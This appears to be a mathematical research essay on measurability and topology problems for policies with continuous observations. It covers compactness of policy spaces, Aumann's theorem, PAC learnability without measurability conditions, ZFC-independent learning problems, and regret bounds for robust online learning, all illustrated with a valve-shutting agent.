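If the gauge has 4,096 possible readings, there are only countably many finite histories, and a deterministic policy picks an action for each. The policies therefore form a countable product of finite sets, which is compact for the same reason as the space of infinite bit strings. To define a metric, we can list the histories and set the distance between two policies to 2^(−k), where k is the position of the first history on which they act differently.

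In a fixed environment, the expected discounted loss is continuous in the policy. Gelb's proof that an optimal policy exists relies on this, and the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* also shows that some deterministic policy is optimal. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected loss is an average of theirs. The proof treats this mixture as a countable sum, although even an agent with two actions has uncountably many deterministic policies. The argument still works if an integral replaces the sum.

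The current definition of a belief function requires only that, for every continuous payoff, the worst-case value be lower semicontinuous in the policy, so the value may drop at a limit of policies but not jump up. As a result, an agent may have no optimal policy, even with finite sets of actions and observations. Suppose it earns 1 − γⁿ if it first shuts the valve at step n, but a predictor that knows its whole policy may reduce its payoff to 0 if it would never shut the valve. Shutting the valve later always earns more, but these policies converge to never shutting it, which has a worst-case value of 0.

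The policy space remains compact when counts are unbounded, because there are still only countably many finite histories. However, some sets of beliefs make worst-case performance discontinuous. Let πₙ be a policy that acts correctly except when the count is n. These policies converge to one that is always correct. If nature can choose any count, each πₙ has a worst-case loss of 1 while the limit has a worst-case loss of 0, so worst-case utility, the negative of this loss, is not lower semicontinuous. A uniformly tight credal set prevents this, because all its distributions put nearly all their probability on a common finite set of counts, where πₙ eventually agrees with the limit. A well-behaved policy space thus depends on having countably many observations, a condition that the interval [0,1] fails even though it is compact.

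### Allowing every function

The most direct way to extend policies to readings in [0,1] is to allow every function from readings to actions. With the product topology, these functions form a compact space by Tychonoff's theorem, but no metric gives this topology. In a metric space, every point has a countable collection of neighbourhoods with only that point in common. Here a basic neighbourhood of a policy restricts its actions at only finitely many readings, so countably many such neighbourhoods restrict them at only countably many readings. Since [0,1] is uncountable, these neighbourhoods always have other policies in common.

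A sequence of policies can have no convergent subsequence even though the space is compact. Let the nth policy shut the valve when the nth binary digit of the reading is 1. For any subsequence, there is a reading whose corresponding digits alternate between 0 and 1. The actions at that reading also alternate, so the subsequence does not converge.

The space also contains non-measurable policies, such as shutting the valve when the reading is in a Vitali set. If the reading is uniformly distributed, the probability that this policy shuts the valve is undefined. Discarding such policies destroys compactness. Any policy agrees with some Borel policy at any finite set of readings, so the Borel policies are dense in the space but not closed.

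The expected loss is not continuous, even at the threshold rule. For a finite set F of readings above 0.7, let π_F be the policy that shuts the valve only at the readings in F. Every neighbourhood of the threshold rule contains such a policy. If the reading is uniformly distributed, each π_F shuts the valve with probability 0 and has an expected loss of 0.3, while the threshold rule has an expected loss of 0. Compactness therefore no longer guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

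A further problem is that evaluating a random policy at an observation may not be a measurable operation. In 1947 Joseph Doob asked about random functions from [0,1] to a compact space that are generated in a jointly measurable way. He wanted to know whether the evaluation map, which takes a point and a function to the function's value at that point, must be measurable with respect to the product of Lebesgue measure and the random function's distribution. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, Dudley's *A Counterexample on Measurable Processes* constructs a Gaussian process for which evaluation is not measurable in this sense.

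### Aumann's theorem

Even if we keep only the Borel policies, no sigma-algebra on them is suitable when both the policy and the reading are random. The probability that the valve shuts is then defined only if the set E of pairs (π, o) with π(o) = shut is an event. Aumann (1961), in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces*, proved that no sigma-algebra on the Borel functions from [0,1] to a two-element set, not even the one containing every subset, makes E measurable in the product sigma-algebra.

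The proof uses the fact that Borel sets come in levels of complexity. Level 1 consists of the open sets, and each later level consists of countable unions of complements of sets from earlier levels. The levels continue through all the countable ordinals, and by a classical theorem none of them contains every Borel set.

Let E be the set of pairs (π, x) such that policy π shuts the valve at reading x, and suppose E were in the product sigma-algebra. Then E could be built from rectangles P × B, where P is a set of policies and B is an open interval of readings, by countable unions and complements in some countable number of stages. For any policy π, replacing each rectangle with B if π is in P, and with the empty set otherwise, turns this into a construction of the set of readings at which π shuts the valve. The number of stages does not depend on π, so all these sets lie below a single countable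 level of the Borel hierarchy. But every Borel set of readings is the set at which some Borel policy shuts the valve, so every Borel set would lie below that level. This is a contradiction, because the Borel hierarchy on the real line keeps producing new sets at every countable level.

The theorem affects a construction in the later infra-Bayesian work that translates a belief function into a belief about the whole world. The construction's states are pairs of a policy and a history that the policy can produce. The set of these pairs is closed when A and O are finite, but with all Borel policies on [0,1] it is not measurable in any product sigma-algebra. If it were, E would be measurable too, which the theorem rules out.

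Aumann also showed that a family of policies has a suitable sigma-algebra exactly when the complexity of its policies stays below some countable level. The policies that shut the valve on an open set of readings form such a family, which includes every threshold rule. But a family of this kind cannot contain every policy that shuts the valve on a finite union of intervals and also be closed under pointwise limits of sequences, since it would then contain every Borel policy. Admitting universally measurable policies, as planning theory does, only enlarges the family.

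### Continuous policies

Continuous policies have bounded complexity, but the only deterministic ones keep the valve always open or always shut. If a continuous deterministic policy used both actions, the readings that lead to "open" and those that lead to "shut" would split [0,1] into two disjoint nonempty open sets, which is impossible because [0,1] is connected.

Cutting the interval at 0.7, as in the earlier example of a temperature limit, makes this threshold rule continuous. An agent that must learn the threshold cannot choose the cut in advance, and no Polish topology makes every threshold rule continuous. Each of the uncountably many rules would need its own member of the topology's base, but a Polish space has a countable base.

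If the agent can randomise, it can make the probability of shutting the valve a continuous function of the reading. For example, it could be 0 up to 0.7 − δ and then rise linearly to 1 at 0.7. If the reading is uniformly distributed, the expected loss is δ/2, which can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small δ. *Near Optimality of Lipschitz and Smooth Policies in Controlled Diffusions* (2024) concerns the same kind of approximation for systems driven by continuous random noise.

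The approximation fails against an opponent that chooses the reading. Let q be the probability that a continuous policy shuts the valve when the reading is exactly 0.7. The policy's expected loss is q at 0.7 and close to 1 − q just above it, so its worst-case loss is at least 1/2. The threshold rule's worst-case loss is 0.

Under the uniform distance, the continuous randomised policies form a Polish space. The space is not compact, because a sequence of ever steeper ramps has no uniformly convergent subsequence. Limiting the policies' slope to L makes the space compact, but the expected loss is then at least 1/(4L) when the reading is uniformly distributed.

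### Ignoring readings of probability zero

One can instead fix a reference distribution μ on readings and treat two policies as the same if they agree with μ-probability 1. The distance between two deterministic policies is then the probability that they act differently, and the resulting space is Polish. Aumann's theorem no longer applies because every Borel set differs from some countable intersection of open sets only by a set of probability zero, so every policy is equivalent to one of bounded Borel complexity.

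This space is still not compact. With a uniform reading, any two of the binary-digit policies differ with probability 1/2, so they have no convergent subsequence. Compactness requires randomised policies and a weaker notion of convergence, the Young-measure topology. In this topology, each policy is treated as the joint distribution of reading and action that it produces when the reading has distribution μ. Policies converge if the expected payoff converges for every bounded payoff that is measurable in the reading and continuous in the action.

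In this topology, the binary-digit policies converge to the policy that tosses a fair coin regardless of the reading. For large n, the nth digit is 1 on about half of every interval of readings, so the expected loss tends to 1/2, the same as for the coin. *Integral representation of Lyapunov exponents* (2026) includes a proof that the space of policies is compact and metrizable if the readings form a standard Borel space and the actions form a compact metric space.

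Unbounded actions again require a tail condition. *Mean-field games with unbounded controls* (2026) gives tightness as the criterion for compactness in this topology. Suppose the agent can also set a pump to any speed, and the nth policy always chooses speed n. These policies have no limit in the Young-measure topology. They have a limit in the topology that Vivek Borkar introduced for randomised controls, but that limit assigns total probability 0 to the set of all speeds, so it is not a policy. Saldi and Yüksel (2025) show in *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology* that the two topologies agree whenever the limit is itself a policy.

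Saldi and Yüksel also study a stronger topology, which they recommend for models of the environment. In that topology the binary-digit policies do not converge to the coin-toss policy, because they choose a definite action at every reading, and a definite action is always a fixed distance from a coin toss. An agent needs this distinction to estimate how the world responds, but ignoring it helps when the agent is searching for an optimal policy.

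A worst-case agent can use the Young-measure topology if every distribution in its credal set has a density with respect to μ. For a single reading, the expected payoff under each distribution is then continuous in the policy. The worst-case payoff is an infimum of these continuous functions, so it is upper semicontinuous. An optimal policy therefore exists if the policy space is compact.

However, belief functions must be lower semicontinuous, which can fail in this topology. Suppose the agent receives reward 1 for shutting the valve and 0 for leaving it open, and its credal set contains every distribution with density at most 2. For the nth binary-digit policy, the credal set includes the uniform distribution on readings whose nth digit is 0. The policy never shuts the valve on those readings, so its worst-case value is 0. The limiting policy tosses a coin, so its expected reward is 1/2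 under every distribution. The worst-case value therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 at the limit, which violates lower semicontinuity. Using this topology would require changing the definition of a belief function.

If nature can choose the reading exactly, no reference distribution works, because it would have to give every reading a positive probability, and a distribution can do this for only countably many. Under the uniform distribution, the threshold rule counts as the same policy as a rule that differs from it only by leaving the valve open at 0.9. If nature picks 0.9, the second rule loses 1 and the threshold rule loses nothing, so the belief function would assign two different beliefs to one policy. This problem does not arise with countably many finite histories, because some distribution gives all of them positive probability.

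### Distributions on histories

With more than one step, choosing a topology separately for each step is not enough. Suppose the agent acts twice, and the nth policy bases both actions on the nth binary digit of the first reading. At each step, the policies converge to a fair coin toss. The two actions always match under every policy in the sequence, but they match only half the time under the limit policy, which tosses a separate coin at each step.

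Working with the joint distribution of the whole history avoids this error. Control theorists use the term *strategic measure* for the distribution on histories that a policy produces in a given environment. In the example, the strategic measures converge to the strategic measure of a policy that chooses its first action by a coin toss and repeats that action at the second step.

If O is [0,1], A is finite, and the distribution of each observation is weakly continuous in the history before it, the strategic measures form a compact metrizable space. The space of histories is compact, so every sequence of strategic measures has a weakly convergent subsequence. Because the environment's kernels are continuous, observations still follow them in the limit, and the conditional distributions of actions under the limit define a policy.

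Without continuity, the strategic measures still form an analytic set, and Yu proves that this set is Borel if the admissible state-action pairs form a Borel set. The same holds for the subsets from nonrandomised, Markov or stationary policies. (A Markov policy uses only the time and the current state, and a stationary policy only the current state.) Both valve actions are always available, so here the strategic measures form a standard Borel space.

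A strategic measure has the drawback of describing a policy in only one environment. If the pressure never exceeds 0.5, the threshold rule and the policy of always leaving the valve open have the same strategic measure, though their measures would differ in an environment where the pressure exceeds 0.5 with positive probability. For countably many environments, a mixture that gives each of them positive probability solves this problem. But an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain uncountably many environments, and if they let nature choose any reading, no mixture works for all of them, because none can give every reading positive probability.

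### Quasi-Borel spaces

Programming languages for probabilistic models face the same obstacle, because their programs can define random functions. Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, respond by starting from random variables instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of permitted functions from R to X, each of which turns a random real number into a random element of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

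- It contains every constant function.
- Applying a measurable function from R to R and then a permitted function gives a permitted function.
- Using a different permitted function on each of countably many disjoint Borel pieces that cover R gives a permitted function.

A map between two such spaces is a morphism if composing it with a permitted function always gives a permitted function. Morphisms are the counterpart of measurable functions.

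In the space of policies, a rule that assigns a policy π_r to each real number r is permitted if π_r(o) is jointly measurable in r and o. Evaluation, which applies a policy to an observation, is then a morphism. For example, suppose r is uniform between 0 and 1 and π_r shuts the valve when the reading exceeds 0.7 − δr. At each reading, the probability that the valve shuts is the same as under the earlier ramp. More generally, Heunen and colleagues show that every kernel with real-valued actions comes from a random function.

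Aumann's theorem still holds, but it concerns events built from rectangles, and quasi-Borel spaces allow more events on pairs. A set of pairs is an event if, for every permitted way of generating a pair from a real number, the real numbers that generate pairs in the set form a Borel set. E is an event by this definition. The space contains every Borel policy, but an agent cannot randomise over policies of unbounded complexity, because Aumann's slicing argument shows that no rule for doing so is jointly measurable.

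For observations in a standard Borel space, probability theory is the same with quasi-Borel spaces as with ordinary measure theory, according to *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020). *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises quasi-Borel spaces by allowing the randomness to come from spaces other than R with its Borel sets. For planning, a natural choice would be R with the universally measurable sets as events.

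The space of Borel policies on [0,1] is still not standard Borel, so theorems about conditional distributions and measurable selection do not automatically apply to it. Taking an infimum over an uncountable credal set can still turn a Borel function into a non-Borel one. A quasi-Borel space also has no topology, so it does not by itself define lower semicontinuity in the policy or guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

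## Whether measurability can decide if a learner succeeds

Suppose the agent with the pressure gauge does not know at what reading it should shut the valve. It gets a sample of readings, drawn independently from an unknown distribution and labelled with the correct action, and must choose a rule that will seldom be wrong on new readings from the same distribution. The central theorem of statistical learning theory describes which classes of rules an agent can learn in problems of this kind. Part of the theorem is false without a measurability condition, although authors typically do not mention one, as Pestov (2011) remarks in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*. The classes used in practice satisfy any reasonable condition of this kind.

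### The theorem and its proof

A concept is a set of observations, such as the readings at which the valve should shut, and a concept class is a collection of concepts. Each observation in the sample is labelled by whether it belongs to an unknown target concept from the class. A learning rule maps each labelled sample to a concept in the class, and its error is the probability that this concept and the target disagree on a new observation. The rule is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if for every ε and δ above 0 there is a sample size beyond which its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target and the distribution. A class is PAC learnable if some rule is PAC for it.

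A class shatters a finite set of observations if its concepts produce every possible labelling of that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single reading either way, but can't shut the valve at the lower of two readings and open it at the higher one. Finite unions of intervals shatter every finite set, so their VC dimension is infinite.

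Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that, under a measurability condition, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem without the condition. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) also omits the condition, and its version adds that every rule that minimises sample error is PAC. When the labels come from a target in the class, such a rule is consistent, meaning it agrees with every label in the sample.

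Proving that a class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned requires almost no measurability, because the argument involves only finitely many points at each sample size. For every m, such a class shatters some set of 2m points. A sample of m readings from the uniform distribution on these points reveals at most half of the labels, and the others could be anything. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, show that for some target the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

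The proof of the other direction must show that a concept that fits the sample is probably close to the target. For a single concept, this follows from the law of large numbers. But the rule chooses its concept after seeing the sample, so the proof needs the probability that *some* concept in the class has a large gap between its error on the sample and its true error. The samples for which this happens form a union of events, one for each concept, and an uncountable union of events may not be an event, although a countable one always is.

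The proof bounds the probability by symmetrisation. It introduces a second sample of the same size, the ghost sample, and replaces each concept's true error with its error on the ghost sample. Both samples have the same distribution, so exchanging the ith reading of one with the ith reading of the other does not change the expected value of the largest gap. Each pair can therefore be exchanged or left alone according to a fair coin toss. Once the 2m readings are fixed, only their labellings matter, and if the VC dimension is d, there are at most (2em/d)^d of them when 2m is larger than d + 1. For each labelling, the coin tosses produce a gap above ρ with probability at most 2exp(−mρ²/2). For threshold rules and samples of 10,000 readings, there are at most 20,001 labellings, and Krapp and Wirth's bound on the expected largest gap is about 0.087.

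Exchanging readings and averaging over the coin tosses first are valid only if the largest gap is a measurable function of the two samples. Otherwise, the gap has no expected value.

### Counterexamples that need an extra axiom

Assuming the continuum hypothesis, Durst and Dudley found a class for which the argument fails. The hypothesis states that every uncountable set of real numbers has as many members as the whole line. It implies that we can order the numbers in [0,1] by a relation ≺ such that every nonempty subset has a first member and every number has only countably many predecessors. For each y, let I_y be the set of predecessors of y. Of any two such sets, one contains the other, so the class of all I_y has VC dimension 1.

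Each concept I_y is countable, so it has probability 0 under the uniform distribution. But every finite sample, however large, lies entirely inside some I_y.

The proof fails when it exchanges a random reading x with a random ghost reading x′. Some concept contains x′ but not x exactly when x′ ≺ x, and by symmetry this should happen with probability 1/2. But for each x, only countably many x′ come before it, so averaging over x′ first gives 0. For each x′, all but countably many x come after it, so averaging over x first gives 1. By Fubini's theorem, the order of averaging makes no difference for a measurable event, so the event x′ ≺ x is not measurable.

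Blumer and co-authors used this to make a learner fail by adding the whole interval [0,1] to the class. Their rule returns the smallest I_y that contains all the positive readings (those in the target), and it is consistent with every sample. But if the target is the whole interval and the distribution is uniform, the rule always returns a countable set, which has error 1.

Pestov points out that a different rule learns the same class. It returns the whole interval whenever all the labels are positive, and otherwise follows the old rule. If the target is the whole interval, the rule's error is 0. If the target is one of the countable sets and the distribution is uniform, the labels are all negative with probability 1, so the rule returns a countable set and its error is 0.

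Pestov's main result generalises this. Under Martin's axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis, every class of universally measurable subsets of a standard Borel space is PAC learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The successful rule arranges the concepts in a transfinite list, in which each has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers, and returns the first one that fits the sample. For a given target, the rule never goes past the target in the list, so all its possible outputs belong to a class with fewer members than there are real numbers. The usual bounds hold for every countable class. Martin's axiom extends them to this one because it implies that a union of null sets (sets of probability 0, or of length 0 on the line) is null if there are fewer of them than there are real numbers.

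Martin's axiom is consistent with ZFC, so ZFC cannot prove that any such class of finite VC dimension is unlearnable. ZFC might still prove that some consistent learning rule fails, and Pestov asked whether it does.

### A counterexample in ZFC

In August 2026, in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues used ZFC alone to construct a consistent rule that fails. They replaced the countable sets I_y with a chain of null sets. A union of countably many null sets is null, but the interval [0,1] is not null, even though it is the union of its single points, each of which is null. There is therefore a smallest cardinal κ such that some family of κ null sets has a union that is not null.

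We index such a family so that each set A_α has fewer than κ predecessors. We then choose Borel null sets C_α one after another, each containing A_α and every earlier C_β. This is possible because a union of fewer than κ null sets is null, and every null set lies inside a Borel null set. The sets C_α form an increasing chain, and their union Y is not null because it contains every A_α.

The distribution has to give Y the largest possible outer probability. Let G be a Borel set that contains Y and has the smallest possible length, and let μ be the uniform distribution on G. Each C_α has probability 0 under μ, but every Borel set that contains Y has probability 1, so Y has outer probability 1.

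The concept class consists of the empty set, the whole interval and all the sets C_α. Given any two of these concepts, one contains the other, so the VC dimension is 1. The rule works as follows:

- If the sample has no positive readings, the rule returns the empty set.
- If it has some and they all lie in Y, the rule returns the first C_α that contains them. There is one, because the sample is finite and the sets increase.
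- If some positive reading lies outside Y, the rule returns the whole interval.

This rule is consistent. If the target is C_β, the first set that contains the positive readings is either C_β or an earlier set inside it, so it contains no negative readings. If the target is the whole interval, there are no negative readings.

Let the target be the whole interval and let μ be the distribution. Whenever all n readings lie in Y, the rule returns a set of probability 0, so its error is 1. By Tonelli's theorem, the samples with all n readings in Y have outer probability 1 for every n, so every event of positive probability contains a sample on which the rule fails. A consistent rule therefore need not be PAC, even for a class of Borel sets with finite VC dimension. The example uses the ordinary Borel sets of [0,1], so a compact observation space does not prevent this failure.

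An outer probability of 1 is weaker than a probability of 1. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can let the sets A_α be the single points of [0,1], so that Y is the whole interval and the rule fails on every sample. In some other models of set theory, Y never contains a Borel set of positive length. The samples on which the rule succeeds then also have outer probability 1, so the rule has no well-defined probability of failing. Pestov's definition of a learning rule requires the error to be a measurable function of the sample. Campos and colleagues do not require this, so their construction does not answer the stricter form of Pestov's question.

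Campos and colleagues note that another rule might learn their class. Pestov's change to the earlier rule in fact works here too. Let the new rule return the whole interval if all the labels are positive, and otherwise the first set in the chain that contains the positive readings, starting from the empty set. If the target is the whole interval, the error is 0. If the target is C_β, with any distribution, the error can exceed ε in two ways:

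- All n readings fall in C_β, although its probability is below 1 − ε. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.
- The positive readings all lie in an earlier set that misses more than ε of the probability of C_β. There are fewer than κ such sets, so even their union misses at least ε. No reading has then landed in a region of probability at least ε, which again happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.

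The new rule therefore fails with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^n, which for ε = 0.1 is about 1% after 50 readings. One consistent rule fails because of the lack of measurability, but the class is still learnable. Neither Pestov nor Campos and colleagues answer whether ZFC guarantees a successful rule for every class of Borel sets with finite VC dimension.

Consistent rules can also differ in this way when measurability is not a problem. Pestov (2010), in *PAC learnability of a concept class under non-atomic measures*, considers the class of all finite sets and their complements, under distributions that give every point probability 0. A rule that returns only the positive readings is consistent, but it learns no target whose complement is finite. A rule that always returns either the empty set or the whole space, depending on the labels, learns every target in the class.

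### Classes with a Borel parametrisation

Krapp and Wirth respond to the counterexamples by stating exactly what the proof needs. They call a class well-behaved if two functions are measurable for all large enough samples: the largest gap between true error and sample error, and the largest gap between the errors on two samples. These conditions don't involve compactness or completeness. They always hold when there are only countably many possible observations, as with a 12-bit thermometer, because every set of observations is then an event.

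They also hold if the class has a countable subclass such that every concept is the limit of a sequence from it, meaning that the sequence eventually gives each observation the same label as the concept. The rules with rational thresholds form such a subclass of the threshold rules. The largest gap over the whole class then equals the largest gap over the countable subclass, which is measurable because a supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable.

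Krapp and Wirth use a result from logic to show that the class of classifiers given by a neural network with a fixed architecture and common activation functions, such as the sigmoid or ReLU, has finite VC dimension. The result applies because one formula, with the weights as parameters, defines all the classifiers in the class. The theorem that these classes are learnable also assumes that every subset of a null set of samples is an event. The usual product sigma-algebra lacks this property for continuous distributions, so one has to complete it with respect to the product distribution.

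Gupta (2026) shows in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* that measurability in this completion is enough, and that a very large family of classes has it. Suppose the observations form a Polish space. A class has a Borel parametrisation if there are a standard Borel space Θ of parameters and a jointly Borel function e(θ, x) that gives the label of x under the concept with parameter θ. The bad event in the proof is that some concept's error on the ghost sample exceeds its error on the first sample by at least ε/2.

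For a Borel target, the gap is a finite sum of Borel functions of θ and the two samples, so the triples of a parameter and two samples for which the gap is at least ε/2 form a Borel set. The bad event is the projection of this set along Θ, so it is analytic and has a probability under every distribution. The target is Borel if it belongs to the class. Gupta checked the main results in Lean.

The bad event need not be Borel. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that is not Borel, and let the class consist of the empty set and every single-point set {a} with a in A. Suppose the target is the empty set and each sample has one reading, x in the first sample and y in the ghost sample. Some concept is wrong on y and right on x exactly when y is in A and differs from x. For a fixed x outside A, this happens exactly when y is in A, so the event is not Borel. A theorem that required the largest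 gap to be Borel would exclude this class, although the proof works for it.

Parametrised models are safe for this reason. A network with k real weights has Θ = R^k and computes its output from the weights and the input by composing Borel functions. Decision trees with real thresholds and countable collections of architectures also qualify. Gupta shows that the property survives when the output of a third model determines which of two models to use for each input. But the property does not ensure a finite VC dimension. For example, the rules "shut the valve when sin(wx) > 0" have a single real parameter w, but they shatter arbitrarily large finite sets.

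The class of Campos and colleagues has no Borel parametrisation, since otherwise every consistent rule would learn it. This holds even if we choose every concept C_α to be a countable intersection of open sets, so the individual concepts are not the cause. By Aumann's criterion for families of policies, we can also put a sigma-algebra on the class that makes membership jointly measurable in the concept and the observation. But the class has no standard Borel parameter space, and without one the projection in Gupta's proof may not be analytic.

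### Learning problems that ZFC does not settle

In 2019, Shai Ben-David and four co-authors published the first learning problem whose solvability is independent of ZFC. In this problem, called estimating the maximum, the learner sees a sample from an unknown distribution concentrated on finitely many points of [0,1] and must name a finite set whose probability under that distribution is at least 1 − ε. A successful rule exists exactly when the number of real numbers is one of ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃, …, the uncountable cardinals reachable from the smallest one, ℵ₁, in finitely many steps. ZFC neither proves nor refutes that the number of real numbers is one of these cardinals.

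Under the continuum hypothesis, the order ≺ provides a rule. Each number has countably many predecessors, so we can fix a list of them. Given a sample of n points, let x be its last member in the order, and let y be the sample point that comes latest in the list for x. The rule returns x and every number in that list up to and including y. This finite set contains the whole sample but depends on only two of its points. If a set determined by two points has probability below 1 − ε, the other n − 2 points all fall into it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−2). There are fewer than n² ways to choose the two points, so the rule fails with probability at most n²(1 − ε)^(n−2).

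K. P. Hart observed that the functions underlying such rules cannot be Borel. A similar argument applies to learners. Suppose a rule's output depends measurably on the sample. Draw N points independently and uniformly from [0,1], with N much larger than the sample size n, and let the unknown distribution be uniform on those N points. The sample contains at most n of them, and the rule returns a finite set. The unseen points are independent of that set, so with probability 1 the set contains none of them, and its probability under the unknown distribution is at most n/N.

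No measurable rule solves the problem, whatever axioms are assumed, but under the continuum hypothesis a non-measurable rule does, so measurability decides here whether a learner can succeed. A program that works from ever better approximations to the readings computes a Borel function, so an actual agent cannot use the non-measurable rule.

In positive-only learning, the sample contains only members of the target, but the learner's error counts mistakes on all observations. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) take a large set A and a separate list of markers b₁, b₂, …. The concepts are all single points and all sets A ∪ {b_j}. After seeing many different points of A, the learner has to return some A ∪ {b_j}, and it risks including the wrong marker. A randomised learner can choose j at random from a long range, so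 it is unlikely to include any particular marker.

A deterministic learner must get this variation from the sample itself. If A has no more points than the real line, the learner can treat the points of A as real numbers and search a fixed list of rational cuts for the first with enough of the sample on each side. The cut and the number of sample points below it then determine j. That number varies from sample to sample, so no particular j is likely. If A is large enough, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem shows that every deterministic rule behaves the same way on all samples of distinct points from some infinite subset of A, and the rule fails on that subset.

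Ben-David and colleagues prove that the existence of a deterministic rule is independent of ZFC when the set A has size ℵ_ω, the first cardinal above all of ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃, …. A standard Borel space has at most as many points as the real line, so the construction with rational cuts always works for this class on such a space.

*A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Bousquet and co-authors, builds learners from games. At each turn an opponent names an observation and the learner names a label. The learner wins if, after finitely many turns, no concept in the class fits all the labels. A winning strategy yields a predictor that predicts the opposite of the strategy's label and advances the game only when that prediction is wrong. Every label played is therefore true, so the target concept fits them all and the learner never wins. Since infinitely many mistakes would let the strategy win, the predictor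 makes only finitely many. A winning strategy exists for the rules "shut the valve when the count exceeds t", with t a natural number, although no fixed number bounds the mistakes for all t.

The general theorem that provides winning strategies does not guarantee that they are measurable, and a predictor based on a non-measurable strategy may have no well-defined probability of error. Bousquet and co-authors therefore assume that the class has a Borel parametrisation by a Polish space. The ranks of positions in the game are then countable, and the learner has a universally measurable winning strategy whenever it has any winning strategy.

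## Whether continuous observations change conclusions that matter for alignment

The learners in the last section had a target rule that fixed the correct label for every reading. An agent in the physical world rarely has such a complete rule, because its hypotheses describe only some features of a more complex environment. The agent may still learn to perform well, and its worst-case value may still guarantee safety, but both conclusions can require extra assumptions when observations are continuous.

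### Learning from incomplete models

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent that repeatedly takes an action, sees an observation and uses a known function of the two to compute a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns to each action a credal set of distributions over observations. In every round, nature may pick any distribution from the true model's set for the chosen action, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it may react to its past behaviour in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

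The agent's regret over T rounds is T times the maximin value of the true model, minus the agent's expected total reward. Appel and Kosoy use this definition instead of comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight, because in some problems of this kind regret against that policy must grow exponentially with episode length. Their standard doesn't make the agent needlessly pessimistic, because if several models are true, an agent with low regret for all of them earns on average at least about as much as the highest of their maximin values.

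When there are only a few actions, the observation space makes no difference to whether the agent can learn. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, use only the rewards, so their guarantees are the same for finite, compact and Polish observation spaces. With A actions, their expected total reward over T rounds is at most about √(TA log A) below that of any fixed action, even if the environment reacts to the agent's past actions. The action with the highest worst-case value earns at least that value in expectation in every round, so the same bound applies to regret against the maximin value.

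Observations become useful when there are too many actions to try separately. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of such a problem by its fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of what each action leads to. The agent chooses a distribution p over actions, and an imaginary opponent then looks for a model M that gives a large regret, which is the maximin value of M minus the expected reward of p under M̄. The regret counts in full only if actions drawn from p would hardly distinguish M from M̄, meaning that the average squared distance between their predictions is at most ε². If this distance is 2ε², only half of the regret counts. The coefficient is the largest regret, weighted in this way, that the opponent can cause when the agent chooses the best p and M̄ is the least favourable estimate.

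The distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square for two distributions μ and ν on a finite set is 1 minus the sum of √(μ(o)ν(o)) over all observations o. It runs from the estimate to the nearest distribution in the model's set, since nature may never use the other distributions in the set. An algorithm that chooses the best p in every round has regret of at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for errors in the estimates. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q < 1.

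The estimates come from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each model and a pessimist who profits when the market overestimates reward. For K models and finitely many possible observations, the total squared error is at most ln(2K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The total overestimate of reward over T rounds is at most √T(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))), also with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 models, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 12 and 470, so the second bound limits the average overestimate to less than 0.05 per round. Neither bound depends on the number of possible observations.

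The proof still needs the number of possible observations to be finite. A bettor's wealth changes by a factor that includes the ratio of its probability for the observation to the market's. An extra bettor always backs the uniform distribution, which forces the market to give every observation a positive probability and so prevents division by zero. There is no uniform distribution on R. On [0,1], ratios of densities could replace ratios of probabilities, but only if all the distributions have densities with respect to one reference distribution. As with spaces of policies, no such reference distribution exists if nature can choose the exact observation.

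To handle infinitely many models, Appel and Kosoy run the market on a finite list that has an entry within Hellinger distance ε of every model. Suppose there is one model for each possible x, under which the gauge reads exactly x. Any two of these models are at distance 1, the maximum, so for any ε below 1 the list needs a separate entry for each possible reading. No finite list can do this when the readings range over [0,1], so the proof fails there, even though a single reading is enough to learn x.

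Appel and Kosoy assume that the class of models is compact so that they can use Sion's minimax theorem to swap the order of the agent's minimisation and the opponent's maximisation.

### Models that constrain averages

In robust linear bandits, each model is a set of linear equations that the distribution of observations must satisfy. Let Z be the dimension of the space of models and W the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds is at most of order Z(1/s + 1)R√(WT), up to logarithmic factors, where s measures the angle at which the equations meet the set of distributions and R is a kind of condition number. The bound does not include the number of actions or observations, although s and R can change when a sensor becomes finer.

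Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) has Z² in place of Z, but it allows outcomes from any compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Regret of order √T can therefore be achieved in these problems with infinitely many possible observations.

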